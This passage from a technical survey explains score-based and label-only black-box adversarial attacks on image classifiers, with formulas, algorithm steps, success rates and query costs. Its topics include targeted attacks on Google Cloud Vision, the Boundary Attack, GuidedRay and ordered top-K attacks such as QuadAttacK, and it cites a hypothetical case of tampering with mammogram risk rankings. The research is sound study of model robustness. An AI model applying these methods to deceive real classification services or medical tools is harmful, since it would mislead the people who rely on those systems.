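Tariolle and Yger also compared the direction of SimBA's changes with that of the oracle attack's changes. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After 500 iterations on ResNet-50, the similarity averaged 0.17 for the untargeted attack and 0.87 with OTS, so the switch clearly redirects the search. But two runs that aim at the same class and try the same random steps will make similar changes almost automatically, so a high similarity doesn't show that the direction is good.

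The most informative test changed the objective of Square Attack. It used ResNet-50 and a limit of 15,000 iterations.

| Objective | Success rate | Mean iterations | Median iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy with OTS | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
| Cross-entropy, oracle target | 99.0% | 1,865 | 640 |
| Margin, untargeted | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |
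| Margin with OTS | 98.7% | 1,583 | 396 |

With its usual margin objective, Square Attack reached a 98.7% success rate without OTS, and adding OTS did not improve it. OTS therefore helps Square Attack only when it uses cross-entropy, so there is no reason to add it when running the attack with its default settings. The margin rows seem to cover fewer images than the other rows, since 98.7% corresponds to 73 out of 74, so the small gap between 98.0% and 98.7% is not meaningful.

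OTS more than doubled the median number of iterations with cross-entropy. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to the 13 hard images on which the attack now succeeds, but slowly. However, adding 13 slow successes to the previous 85 shifts the median by only six or seven places in the sorted list, so OTS may also have slowed the search on some easy images.

Even the oracle didn't improve Bandits, so a poor choice of target can't be the whole explanation. Tariolle and Yger suggest that an estimated gradient already gives the search a direction. The cross-entropy gradient supports this, because it weights each rival class by its probability, so the runner-up gets the largest weight. SimBA and Square Attack, by contrast, accept any random step that helps, however indirect. The paper doesn't test this explanation separately.

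### Adversarially trained networks

OTS also made no significant difference on two networks trained on adversarial examples. Tariolle and Yger attacked 50 images on each. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of them and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, depending on the network and the mode.

They explain this by how difficulty is distributed across images. On the ordinary ResNet-50, many images take between 100 and 5,000 iterations, and a better direction saves time on these. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded in under 100 iterations or failed on most images, and only nine or ten fell in between. It failed on 22 images in one mode and 21 in each of the others, and these were nearly the same images in every mode. If no adversarial example exists within the bound, choosing a better target cannot help.

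The evidence for that last step is weak. Square Attack can fail on an image even when another search would find an adversarial example, as Ughi and colleagues showed in targeted tests on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. With only 50 images, the experiment was also too small to detect a gain of a few points.

### Whether a margin could replace OTS

SimBA and Square Attack, which Tariolle and Yger tested, receive every class's probability with each query. Subtracting the logarithms of two probabilities gives the difference between their logits, so an attacker using either method can compute a margin at every iteration. Tariolle and Yger are therefore wrong about these attacks when they argue that an attacker can't simply switch to a margin because it needs the logits at every iteration, whereas OTS only needs to know the runner-up once.

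Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, had already built an attack this way. Their untargeted objective is Carlini and Wagner's margin with log-probabilities in place of logits:

max( log p_y − (largest log p_j among all j ≠ y) , −κ )

ZOO estimates the gradient of this objective by raising and lowering an input value by 0.0001 and comparing the results. Its developers found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class. A search that only compares candidates could use the difference between the plain probabilities, which has the same sign as the difference between their logarithms.

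OTS does have a smaller advantage. After the switch, it needs only the target class's score, p_t, which could help when a service returns only a few scores. Tariolle and Yger say that OTS suits any attack that reveals a ranking of the classes, even one that works with labels. But the attack still has to detect whether a small step made the target class more likely, and a small step rarely changes the ranking. All three attacks in their experiments had access to the full list of probabilities.

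OTS improves on lowering p_y, but it may not improve on using a margin. Testing SimBA with a margin would settle this, but no one has done so. A margin would need no extra queries, since SimBA already receives the scores. It might do just as well as OTS, because SimBA's small steps rarely change the runner-up early in the search. If the runner-up did change later, the margin would follow the new one, and the steps SimBA had taken for the old one would waste part of the permitted change, because SimBA cannot undo them.

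### A target chosen afresh at every query

The margin updates its target at every query, while OTS keeps the same one. The last two rows of the Square Attack table come closest to a direct comparison. Locking the target left the success rate at 98.7% and raised the mean number of iterations from 1,453 to 1,583, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Fixing the target and letting the rival change can both fail. A fixed target may be unreachable within the bound while another class comes close. Tariolle and Yger suggest releasing the target when it drops in the ranking, but leave this to future work. If the rival changes, successive steps may cancel each other. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected this when the targeted margin performed poorly in Square Attack. They still use the margin for untargeted attacks, where it works well, probably because an untargeted attack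 needs only one rival to overtake the true class, while a targeted attack has to keep every rival below the target.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, also update the target at every query, in a very different kind of attack. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The attack turns a photograph partly back into noise and lets the model restore it in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, it runs a score-based search, such as SimBA or Square Attack, on the model's compressed version of the image. The search raises

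largest log p_j among all j ≠ y

so it always favours whichever wrong class currently leads. The attack sets no bound on how far the pixels of the final image may move, and tries to keep the picture natural-looking instead.

The attack can optionally use the runner-up again. It makes one more query at each step to find the current runner-up, and the diffusion model steers the restoration towards images of that class. Chen and colleagues measured the average accuracy of eleven networks on the altered images, with up to 60 queries per search, or 360 per image, not counting the steering queries. The networks labelled 89.4% of the unaltered images correctly.

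| Search | No steering | Weaker steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 79.6% | 73.4% | 65.9% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| ZOsignSGD (estimates gradients) | 21.3% | 14.6% | 11.7% |

Steering works only when combined with the search. Without any search, the weaker setting left ResNet-50 at 85.2% accuracy. Steering also makes the pictures less faithful, since features of the runner-up class can appear in them.

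These results show that steering towards the current runner-up works better than not steering, but Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed target. Updating the target may matter more here than in SimBA or Square Attack, because each restoration step pulls the image back towards its original class and can change which other class is closest. Running the same attack with the target fixed to the first runner-up would test this.

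## Google Cloud Vision: searching with an incomplete list of scores

SimBA, Square Attack and OTS all depend on the score of a particular class, which the classifier always returned in their ImageNet tests. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labeling service, returns only its leading labels and their scores. An untargeted attacker can work with this list because the label they want to remove stays on it until the attack succeeds. A targeted attacker usually has no target score to measure. If the photograph shows skiers and the target is "dog", the list doesn't include "dog", and a change that makes "dog" slightly more likely doesn't alter the list. If a service returned the top five of 1,000 classes, only 4 of the 999 wrong classes would appear beside the true one, so a random target would be missing 99.6% of the time.

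Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, avoided this problem by starting from an image that already had the target label, such as a photograph of a dog, and moving it towards the skiing photograph in small steps. They kept the target label on the list throughout, so they always had a score to raise.

### Estimating a gradient from paired queries

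To raise the target's score, the attacker needs to know which small changes help. Ilyas and colleagues estimate this with natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing method for optimising without gradients. The attacker draws a random noise pattern u, with one normally distributed number for each colour value in the image. They then send two queries, one with a little of the pattern added to the image and one with the same amount subtracted. After m such pairs, the estimate is

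gradient of p_t ≈ 1/(2mσ) · sum over i = 1 to m of [ p_t(x′ + σ·u_i) − p_t(x′ − σ·u_i) ] · u_i

Here p_t(…) is the target's probability for the image in brackets, and σ sets the strength of the noise (0.001 in the experiments).

The difference in square brackets, divided by 2σ, is roughly the slope of p_t in the direction u_i. Suppose an image had only two values, and p_t rose by 3 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second. The slope along the pattern (1, 1) is 4, so that pattern contributes 4 × (1, 1) = (4, 4). The slope along (1, −1) is 2, so that pattern contributes (2, −2). These contributions average to (3, 1), which is the true gradient.

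With random patterns, the estimate is right only on average. If g is the true gradient, a pair using pattern u contributes (g·u)u, whose entry j is the sum over all k of g_k·u_k·u_j. The product u_k·u_j averages 0 when k and j differ and 1 when they are equal, so entry j averages g_j.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, per estimate. An Inception-v3 image has 268,203 values, so 25 patterns capture very little of the gradient. By a rough calculation, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.01, so the two are almost at right angles. The estimate still points slightly toward the true gradient, because their dot product is an average of squared slopes and can't be negative. The attack compensates by taking many small PGD steps, with momentum that carries part of the earlier estimates into the next step.

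Ilyas and colleagues say NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimating attacks such as ZOO. But they didn't run the two side by side, because ZOO limits the L2 norm and their attack limits the L-infinity norm.

### Moving from the target image to the original

When the service returns the top k labels with their scores, the attack runs as follows:

1. Take an image of the target class and clip every value to within 0.5 of the original photograph's, on a scale from 0 to 1.
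2. Estimate the gradient of p_t and take a step that raises p_t.
3. If the target has dropped off the list, go back and take a shorter step. If even the shortest permitted step fails, loosen the bound slightly and tighten it more slowly from then on.
4. Tighten the bound by 0.001 and return to step 2. Stop when the bound reaches ε and the target is the top label.

The paper prints step 2 with a minus sign, which would lower p_t. The minus sign is correct only if the gradient is of a loss, such as −log p_t.

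Each time the attack tightens the limit, the picture looks more like the skiers and its score for "dog" tends to fall. Each gradient step raises that score again. At the published rate, reducing the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries. An attacker with all the scores can start at the original photograph, so some of the extra queries are needed because this search starts far from it, not directly because scores are missing.

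### Replacing the score with a rank

Some services return an ordered list of labels without any scores. Ilyas and colleagues then score an image by the target's place on the list:

R(x′) = k − rank of t for x′

A rank changes in jumps, and most small changes to the image don't affect it. The attack therefore adds random noise to several copies of the image, changing each value by at most 0.001, and averages R over the copies. This average changes more gradually than the rank, so NES can estimate its gradient as it would for a probability.

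Suppose the service returns five labels, so k = 5, and the attacker tests four noisy copies of each of two images.

| | Ranks of the target | k minus rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2, 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 3, 0 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3 |

The search prefers image 2.

The formula doesn't specify a value for a copy whose list omits the target. The attacker knows only that the target's rank in that copy is worse than k, so they have to choose a value, and their choice can change which image the search selects. Suppose the target ranks first in three copies of image A and is absent from the fourth, while it ranks third in all four copies of image B. Image B scores 2. If absence counts as −1, the value for sixth place, image A scores 2.75 and the search selects it. If absence counts as −5, image A scores 1.75 and the search selects image B.

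The gap matters most when k = 1, the case that Ilyas and colleagues tested. A target at the top of the list scores 1 − 1 = 0, so absence needs a lower score, or every image would score the same. If absence scores −1, the average is minus the share of noisy copies that lose the target label, and the search looks for changes that help more copies keep it. This share is useful only near the boundary between two labels, because further inside the target's region every copy keeps the label. The reversed search suits this well because each tightening of the bound pushes the image back towards the boundary.

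### The price of each missing piece

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with random target classes and an L-infinity bound of 0.05. They used 1,000 images, but only 100 for the label-only attack.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

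Removing every score except the top one increased the number of queries about fourfold, and removing that score too increased it another 54-fold. Averaging explains nearly all of the second increase. Without scores, each of the 50 probabilities in the NES formula becomes an average over 50 noisy copies, so a gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. The attacks with and without the top score both needed roughly 1,000 estimates.

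Guo and colleagues gave the price of Google's service in 2019 as $1.50 per 1,000 images. At that price, the three median query counts would cost about $17, $74 and $4,050 per attacked image.

*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports means instead of medians. With all the scores, the attack took a mean of 24,780 queries, about twice the later median, so a minority of images must have needed far more queries than the rest. With the top ten scores, it succeeded on 95.5% of images at a mean of 104,342 queries. The later test with one score reports only a median, so we can't tell how much the other nine scores help.

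The 2017 version also describes a search for images that keep the target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees. Ten such images took an average of 3.78 million queries each, even with all the scores available. They kept the target label in 95.7% of random rotations.

Square Attack has since overtaken the result for all scores, with a median about a quarter as high under the same bound.

### Skiers labelled "dog"

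Google Cloud Vision was harder to attack than the ImageNet network. Google did not publish a full list of labels, the number of labels returned varied from image to image, and the scores were neither probabilities nor logits. The scores for one image could add up to far more than 1, so one label's score could rise without any other label's score falling.

Ilyas and colleagues chose a photograph of skiers for which the service's labels included "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog". They started from a photograph of a dog and used the attack for partial scores, with a bound of 0.1, twice the one in the ImageNet tests. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service's top label was "dog" at 91%, followed by "dog like mammal" at 87% and "snow" at 84%. None of the nine labels shown for it referred to skiing. They describe this as the first targeted attack on the service, but they show only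 one image and don't report how many queries it took.

The 2017 version also includes an untargeted attack on the service, using a picture of a rifle. The attack lowered the highest score among labels similar in meaning to "gun". This wider goal rules out trivial successes, such as replacing "firearm" with "weapon".

### Removing three labels with SimBA

Guo and colleagues took a similar approach when they ran SimBA, which adds or subtracts random patterns, on the same service. Their goal was untargeted, but they required all three of the original top labels to disappear from the top of the list. The objective was the highest score among those three labels:

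largest score among the original top three labels

The service returns these scores at the start, so the attacker can begin from the original photograph. If a label drops off the list, the attacker no longer sees its score but has already achieved their goal for that label. A targeted attacker, however, is set back if the target label drops off the list.

SimBA removed the top three labels from 70% of 50 images within 5,000 calls. The Low Frequency Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 25% with the same number of calls. Guo and colleagues counted it as successful only if its change to the image was no larger than the largest change in a successful SimBA run.

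In one example, the top label for a picture of camera equipment was "camera accessory" at 87%. "Weapon" and "gun" were already on the list, at 53% and 61%, and the attack raised both to 94%, making them the top labels. In the skiers example, by contrast, "dog" was not on the original list.

We can't use these two experiments to measure how much harder a targeted attack on the service is. Ilyas and colleagues show a single success without a query count, whereas Guo and colleagues give a success rate over 50 images. The two groups also measured the changes to images differently. Ilyas and colleagues limited the L-infinity norm to 0.1 in the skiing attack, while Guo and colleagues set no fixed bound for SimBA and reported the L2 norm. Even if the limits and sample sizes matched, removing three labels is a different task from bringing one new label to the top.

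### What the service returns now

An attacker still receives much the same information. According to Google Cloud's guide to label detection, the service returns ten results by default, and users can request a different number. A longer list would be more likely to include the attacker's target label. As of August 2026, Google Cloud still describes a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each label, and a "topicality" value that measures how central the label is to the picture.

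Google Cloud announced an improved label-detection model on August 23, 2024. The 2018 and 2019 attacks targeted an older model, so their success rates may not apply to the current one.

### The Boundary Attack

Ilyas and colleagues were not alone in searching backwards from an image that already had the right label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, independently introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the top label and never estimates a gradient. For a targeted attack it starts from an image of the target class. For an untargeted one it starts from random noise, drawing new noise until the classifier gives a wrong label. It then repeats these steps:

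1. Take a random sideways step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original.
2. If the label still meets the goal, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if its label still meets the goal. Otherwise return to the previous one.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Over short distances, the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, so about half of all short sideways steps should stay on the right side of it. If far fewer do, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curve to matter, and the attack shortens them.

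The final changes were about as small as those of attacks with full access to the model. Brendel and colleagues measured the squared L2 change divided by the number of input values, and took the median over all images:

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | Boundary, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | Boundary, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0022 | 0.0036 | 0.0048 | 0.0065 |
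| CIFAR-10 | 0.0000075 | 0.0000056 | 0.000030 | 0.000033 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 0.00000057 | 0.00000029 | 0.0000057 | 0.0000099 |

After taking square roots to compare distances, a targeted Boundary Attack ended 1.3 times as far from the original as an untargeted one on MNIST, 2.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 times on ImageNet. The ImageNet targets were random, while the MNIST and CIFAR-10 targets were the next class in numerical order.

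An untargeted run of the attack on ResNet-50 took an average of 1.2 million queries, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Most of these queries went into refining changes that were already small. In a targeted example, people could see only a tiger cat in the image after about 10,000 queries, while the classifier still labeled it "Dalmatian". Query counts for attacks of this kind therefore depend heavily on when the attacker stops.

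A label-only attack is also unaffected by the scale of the scores. Defensive distillation, which had stopped attacks that followed the cross-entropy gradient, did not stop the Boundary Attack. The attack needed changes about 1.5 times as large on the distilled CIFAR-10 network as on the ordinary one.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models from the company Clarifai that recognise brands and celebrities. The service returned some confidence scores, but the attack used only the predicted names. Most of the changes to the images were much larger than on ImageNet, and some left slightly visible noise.

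### Turning labels into a distance

Xu, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) that the Boundary Attack wastes queries because it relies on random steps and makes little use of earlier answers. Its successors get more information from each label. HopSkipJump (2020), for example, estimates the gradient's direction from labels near the boundary, then uses a binary search to return the image to the boundary.

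Other attacks replace the missing score with a distance. For a direction θ, they define

f(θ) = smallest λ > 0 for which x + λ·θ/|θ| meets the goal

This is how far the attacker must go from the original image in that direction before the label becomes wrong, or becomes t in a targeted attack. Unlike a label, the distance can change gradually as the direction changes, so it can serve as an objective. The attacker finds it by binary search, which takes about ten queries to narrow a range of 1 to 0.001.

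An attack called Sign-OPT often avoids this search. It compares a new direction with the current one by sending a single query in the new direction at the current distance. If the returned label meets the attack's goal, the boundary is no farther away in the new direction. The query shows whether the new direction is better, but not by how much.

Xu and colleagues' attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum and estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current direction. A variant also uses gradients from surrogate models, computed from the same untargeted and targeted margins that score-based attacks use. They report that both attacks needed fewer queries than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the remaining error of ARS-OPT shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps.

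RayS simplifies the search by allowing only directions that move every value up or down by the same amount. It starts by moving them all up, then reverses blocks of values and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance to the decision boundary. RayS was designed for untargeted attacks under the L-infinity norm, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the same objective for a newer untargeted attack.

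### Targeted label-only attacks in 2026

With a random target on ImageNet, RayS has the same difficulty as an attacker whose target is missing from the list. It needs a direction that reaches the target class at some distance, and raising every pixel value rarely does. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a direction by subtracting the original image from an image of the target class and keeping only the sign of each difference. On ImageNet, directions found this way reached the target 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from images of other classes.

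Since most of these directions still fail, GuidedRay tries many. Each time, it rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the reference image, computes a new direction and tests it with one query. Variety improved the odds in tests on CIFAR-10, where at least one direction worked in 73% of trials with a set of 200 similar directions and in 98% with a varied set. Individual directions succeeded about equally often in both sets. Once GuidedRay finds a direction that works, it shortens the distance with the block reversals from RayS.

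Yuan and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset with random targets and at most 5,000 queries. Every attack except RayS received one reference image. Another recent attack, Bounce, is based on the geometry of the boundary.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, bound 0.03 | CIFAR-100, bound 0.03 | ImageNet, bound 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
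| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

On ImageNet, GuidedRay beat HopSkipJump, an attack six years older, by less than five points. Extra reference images made a much larger difference. With 30 of them, GuidedRay succeeded on 77.4% of ImageNet images. Yuan and colleagues did not give the other attacks 30 references, so this figure doesn't show that GuidedRay's method is that much better.

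Targeted label-only attacks clearly need fewer queries than they did in 2018, but it is hard to say how many fewer. A limit of 5,000 queries is less than a five-hundredth of Ilyas and colleagues' median of 2.7 million. However, their attack succeeded on 90% of images under a bound of 0.05, while GuidedRay's ImageNet bound was four times as large, allowing each value to change by a fifth of its range.

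Adversarial training still limits these attacks. On two defended CIFAR-10 networks, GuidedRay reached the target on only 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries, and no other attack tested exceeded 1.3%. Yuan and colleagues did not run a targeted attack with full access to the same networks, so their results do not show how many of the remaining images had an adversarial example within the bound.

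## Top-K attacks: changing several places in the ranking

Most of the attacks so far stop once the first label is wrong. This may achieve little against applications that use the first K labels, such as search engines and image-annotation services. *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) measured how far ordinary attacks push the true class down the ranking of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner attack with a long search succeeded on every image, but the true class stayed in the top five for 87.0% of them. With a shorter search, which leaves larger changes to the image, the true class stayed in the top five for 50.5%.

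The Carlini-Wagner attack ends almost on the boundary between two classes, so the true class often ranks just behind the target. Ten steps of PGD left the true class in the top five on only 6.7% of images, but PGD changes the image much more. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-Box Attack* (2022) attributes the true class's high rank after an attack to the commonly used losses, which favour fooling the network quickly over pushing the true class far down.

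An attacker may also want the whole list to look plausible. In *QuadAttacK*, Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) describe a hypothetical tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. To delay a patient's treatment, an attacker could replace "very high" with "moderate, low, minimal", in that order. A list such as "low, very high, minimal" would make a doctor suspicious. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) argue that regulators want tests of the whole ranking. They cite a guideline from NIST, the US standards institute, but it is weak support because it is about differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise.

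### Three goals

Let T be a set of K wrong classes that the attacker has chosen. A top-K attack can have one of three goals:

- Untargeted: the true class is not in the first K places.
- Unordered targeted: the classes in T fill the first K places, in any order.
- Ordered targeted: the classes in T fill the first K places in a chosen order, t_1 to t_K.

With 10 classes and K = 3, the nine wrong classes can fill the first three places in 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways. Each set of three classes has six possible orders, so there are 504 / 6 = 84 sets.

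| Goal | Number of different goals | Top-three rankings that satisfy each |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 | 504 |
| Unordered targeted | 84 | 6 |
| Ordered targeted | 504 | 1 |

With 1,000 classes and K = 5, there are about 8 trillion sets and 985 trillion orders.

Any input that satisfies an ordered goal also satisfies the unordered goal for the same classes, and any input that satisfies an unordered goal also satisfies the untargeted one. The smallest possible change therefore stays the same or grows with each stricter goal. The same is true when the attacker adds a class to the end of an ordered list, because the longer list includes the shorter one. An input that satisfies a longer unordered list, however, may not satisfy a shorter one. If "truck", "dog" and "fox" fill the first three places in that order, the attacker has reached the unordered goal for all three classes but not the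 one for "dog" and "fox" with K = 2.

### From inequalities to a sum of margins

In terms of the logits, the three conditions are:

untargeted: z_y < K-th largest z_j among all j ≠ y

unordered: smallest z_t in T > largest z_j outside T

ordered: z_t1 > z_t2 > … > z_tK > largest z_j outside T

For K = 1, these are the usual conditions for a single label. For the cat photograph, an untargeted attack with K = 1 has to close a gap of 0.88 logits between "cat" and "dog". With K = 2, it must also push "cat" below "fox", a gap of 1.79 logits.

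The untargeted and unordered conditions each compare just two scores, so a single margin can serve as the objective. The ordered condition needs several comparisons. With 10 classes and K = 3 there are nine: two between neighbouring targets, and seven between the last target and the remaining classes. Zhang and Wu combine them into a sum of K margins:

L = sum over i = 1 to K of max( 0 , largest z_j outside {t_1, …, t_i} − smallest z_t in {t_1, …, t_i} )

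Term i is zero once the first i targets all rank above every other class, so the sum is zero when the whole order is right. With K = 1, the sum is the Carlini-Wagner margin for one target.

An invented example shows why the ordered goal is the hardest. The true class is "cat", and the attacker wants "dog", "fox" and "truck" in the first three places, in that order. The first two margins must fall below zero, and the ordered sum must reach zero.

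| | cat | dog | fox | ship | truck | Untargeted margin | Unordered margin | Ordered sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| After the step | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 | −1 | 3 |

Before the step, the three targets are in the right order relative to one another. All three terms of the sum compare a target with "cat", so raising any of the targets lowers the sum equally, and "truck" overtakes the other two. The step achieves the untargeted and unordered goals and lowers the ordered sum from 7 to 3, but it breaks the targets' correct order.

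Paniagua and colleagues describe a similar case as a main weakness of this objective. The wrong order now adds to the sum, so later steps can correct it, but this uses up steps. The problem grows with K, since a change that moves one target into place can move several others out of place.

### A chosen distribution as the objective

Zhang and Wu also propose an alternative, adversarial distillation, in which the attacker specifies a full confidence vector and tries to make the network reproduce it. The first target gets a logit of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4, and so on. Every other class gets a logit between about −1 and 1, depending on how close its name is in meaning to the targets' names. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities q_j. For K = 5 on ImageNet, the targets receive about 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%, and the other 995 classes share the remaining 2%.

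The attack then minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

sum over all j of p_j · log(p_j / q_j)

This is zero only when the network's probabilities p_j equal the chosen q_j. The objective also pushes the true class down, since its chosen probability is tiny. But an attacker needs only the right order, and the divergence also penalises the wrong distances between targets. Paniagua and colleagues object that it also imposes an order on the classes outside T.

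*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019), an earlier version of the work, compares the two objectives on ResNet-50 with random targets. Its sum of margins differs slightly from the formula above. Each search tried nine values of the constant, with 30 or 1,000 gradient steps per value.

| K | Steps | Sum of margins: success, L2 change | Chosen distribution: success, L2 change |
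|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 30 | 99.9%, 1.27 | 99.9%, 0.70 |
| 5 | 9 × 30 | 29.3%, 7.94 | 80.7%, 5.13 |
| 1 | 9 × 1,000 | 100%, 0.52 | 100%, 0.47 |
| 5 | 9 × 1,000 | 100%, 2.16 | 100%, 1.35 |

With the long search, attacks using either objective always succeeded, and changing five ordered places required a change to the input about three to four times as large as changing one. With the short search, it required a change six to seven times as large as changing one, and many of the attacks on five places failed.

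The size of the change also depends on the targets. With the chosen distribution and the long search, the average change was 0.65 when the targets were the five wrong classes that scored highest on the original image, and 1.47 when they were the five that scored lowest. The difference was smaller when targets were chosen by the meaning of their names, with an average change of 1.05 for the most similar and 1.39 for the least. The network's ranking is therefore a better guide to which targets are easy than the meaning of their names.

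### QuadAttacK: satisfying all the inequalities at once

QuadAttacK avoids combining the inequalities into a single number. It relies on the fact that the last layer of most image networks is linear. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector v, and the logits are A·v + B, where A and B are fixed. Each inequality between logits is then a linear inequality in v. The attack repeats these steps:

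1. Run the network on the current image and record v.
2. Find the closest vector v′ for which every required inequality holds by at least 0.2.
3. Take one gradient step on the image that brings its features closer to v′ and keeps the change to the image small.

Step 2 minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. This is a quadratic programme, which standard software can solve reliably. Targets already in the right order stay in order in v′, but the image may still lose that order because step 3 moves its features only part of the way.

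Paniagua and colleagues reran both of Zhang and Wu's objectives for comparison. The table gives average results on the network DenseNet-121, with random targets and a single value of the constant.

| K | Steps | Sum of margins: success | Chosen distribution: success | QuadAttacK: success | QuadAttacK: L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.26 |
| 5 | 30 | 53.6% | about 90% | 92.8% | 2.28 |
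| 10 | 60 | 13.9% | 51.1% | 99.6% | 4.63 |
| 15 | 60 | failed | failed | 98.5% | 6.18 |
| 20 | 60 | failed | failed | 91.8% | 7.80 |

For 20 places, QuadAttacK's success rate was only 59.6% on the Vision Transformer ViT-B and 25.5% on ResNet-50, so the DenseNet figures are unusually good. The changes are also no longer small at K = 20, where the largest change to a single colour value averaged 0.09, nearly three times the 8/255 that researchers often treat as invisible.

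These sizes depend heavily on how long the search runs. For K = 10, trying nine values of the constant instead of one reduced the average L2 change on DenseNet-121 from 4.63 to 1.59. QuadAttacK's advantage is clearest when computation is limited, because Zhang and Wu's older objectives always succeeded at K = 5 when given 1,000 steps per constant.

### RisingAttacK: solving the problem in the image

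The closest feature vector isn't always the one that takes the smallest change to the image. RisingAttacK therefore applies the inequalities to the image itself. Near a given image x_a, it approximates the network by

z(x) ≈ z(x_a) + J · (x − x_a)

where J holds the gradient of every logit with respect to every input value. The inequalities become linear in x, and the attack looks for the smallest change that satisfies them. It then recalculates J at the new image and repeats. At first it stays close to the current image, to reach the goal quickly, and later it measures distance from the original, to shrink the total change.

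For a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet image, J has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, which makes the problem too large to solve repeatedly. RisingAttacK keeps the rows for the targets and combines or drops most of the others, so little more than 100 rows remain when K = 20.

This also explains the paper's title. Moving the image in a direction that affects none of the score differences only makes the change larger, so the smallest solution contains no such movement. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, that solution combines at most as many directions as there are inequalities. The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds a set of such directions at right angles to one another.

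Paniagua and colleagues tested RisingAttacK with up to 30 ordered targets on four ImageNet networks and report that it consistently beat QuadAttacK. Their measure combines success rate and size of change, so an attack can score better by improving on either.

### GSBA-K: a top-K attack with scores alone

Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, attack the first K places using only the confidence vector. Their attack, GSBA-K, handles the untargeted goal and the unordered targeted one. It first reaches the region of images that meet the goal, then moves along the boundary of that region towards the original image:

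1. Add 30 random broad wave patterns to the image, one at a time, and query each result. Combine the patterns into an estimated direction, take a step that way, and repeat until the goal is met.
2. Use binary search between this image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
3. Query around the boundary point and estimate the direction that leads most directly into the region.
4. Search for a new boundary point along a semicircle that bends towards the original. Return to step 3 until the queries run out.

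Later rounds use more queries for each estimate, because the number grows with the square root of the round.

For the untargeted goal, the attack computes

F(x) = (K-th largest p_j among all j ≠ y) − p_y

which is positive once the true class is out of the first K places. At the boundary F is about zero, so its value after adding a pattern shows how much the pattern helped. The estimated direction is the sum of all the patterns, each multiplied by its F.

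The targeted goal needs a more careful weighting, so in step 1 GSBA-K multiplies the number of target classes whose probability rose by their total rise. Suppose three target classes have probabilities of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. One pattern changes them to 0.13, 0.14 and 0.11, and another to 0.11, 0.12 and 0.11. Both raise the lowest probability by the same amount, but the first raises all three, so its weight is 3 × 0.03 = 0.09, nine times the second's 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. At the boundary, the attack also ignores patterns that meet the goal while lowering every target's probability. These calculations need the score of every target, which a service that returns a short list usually withholds.

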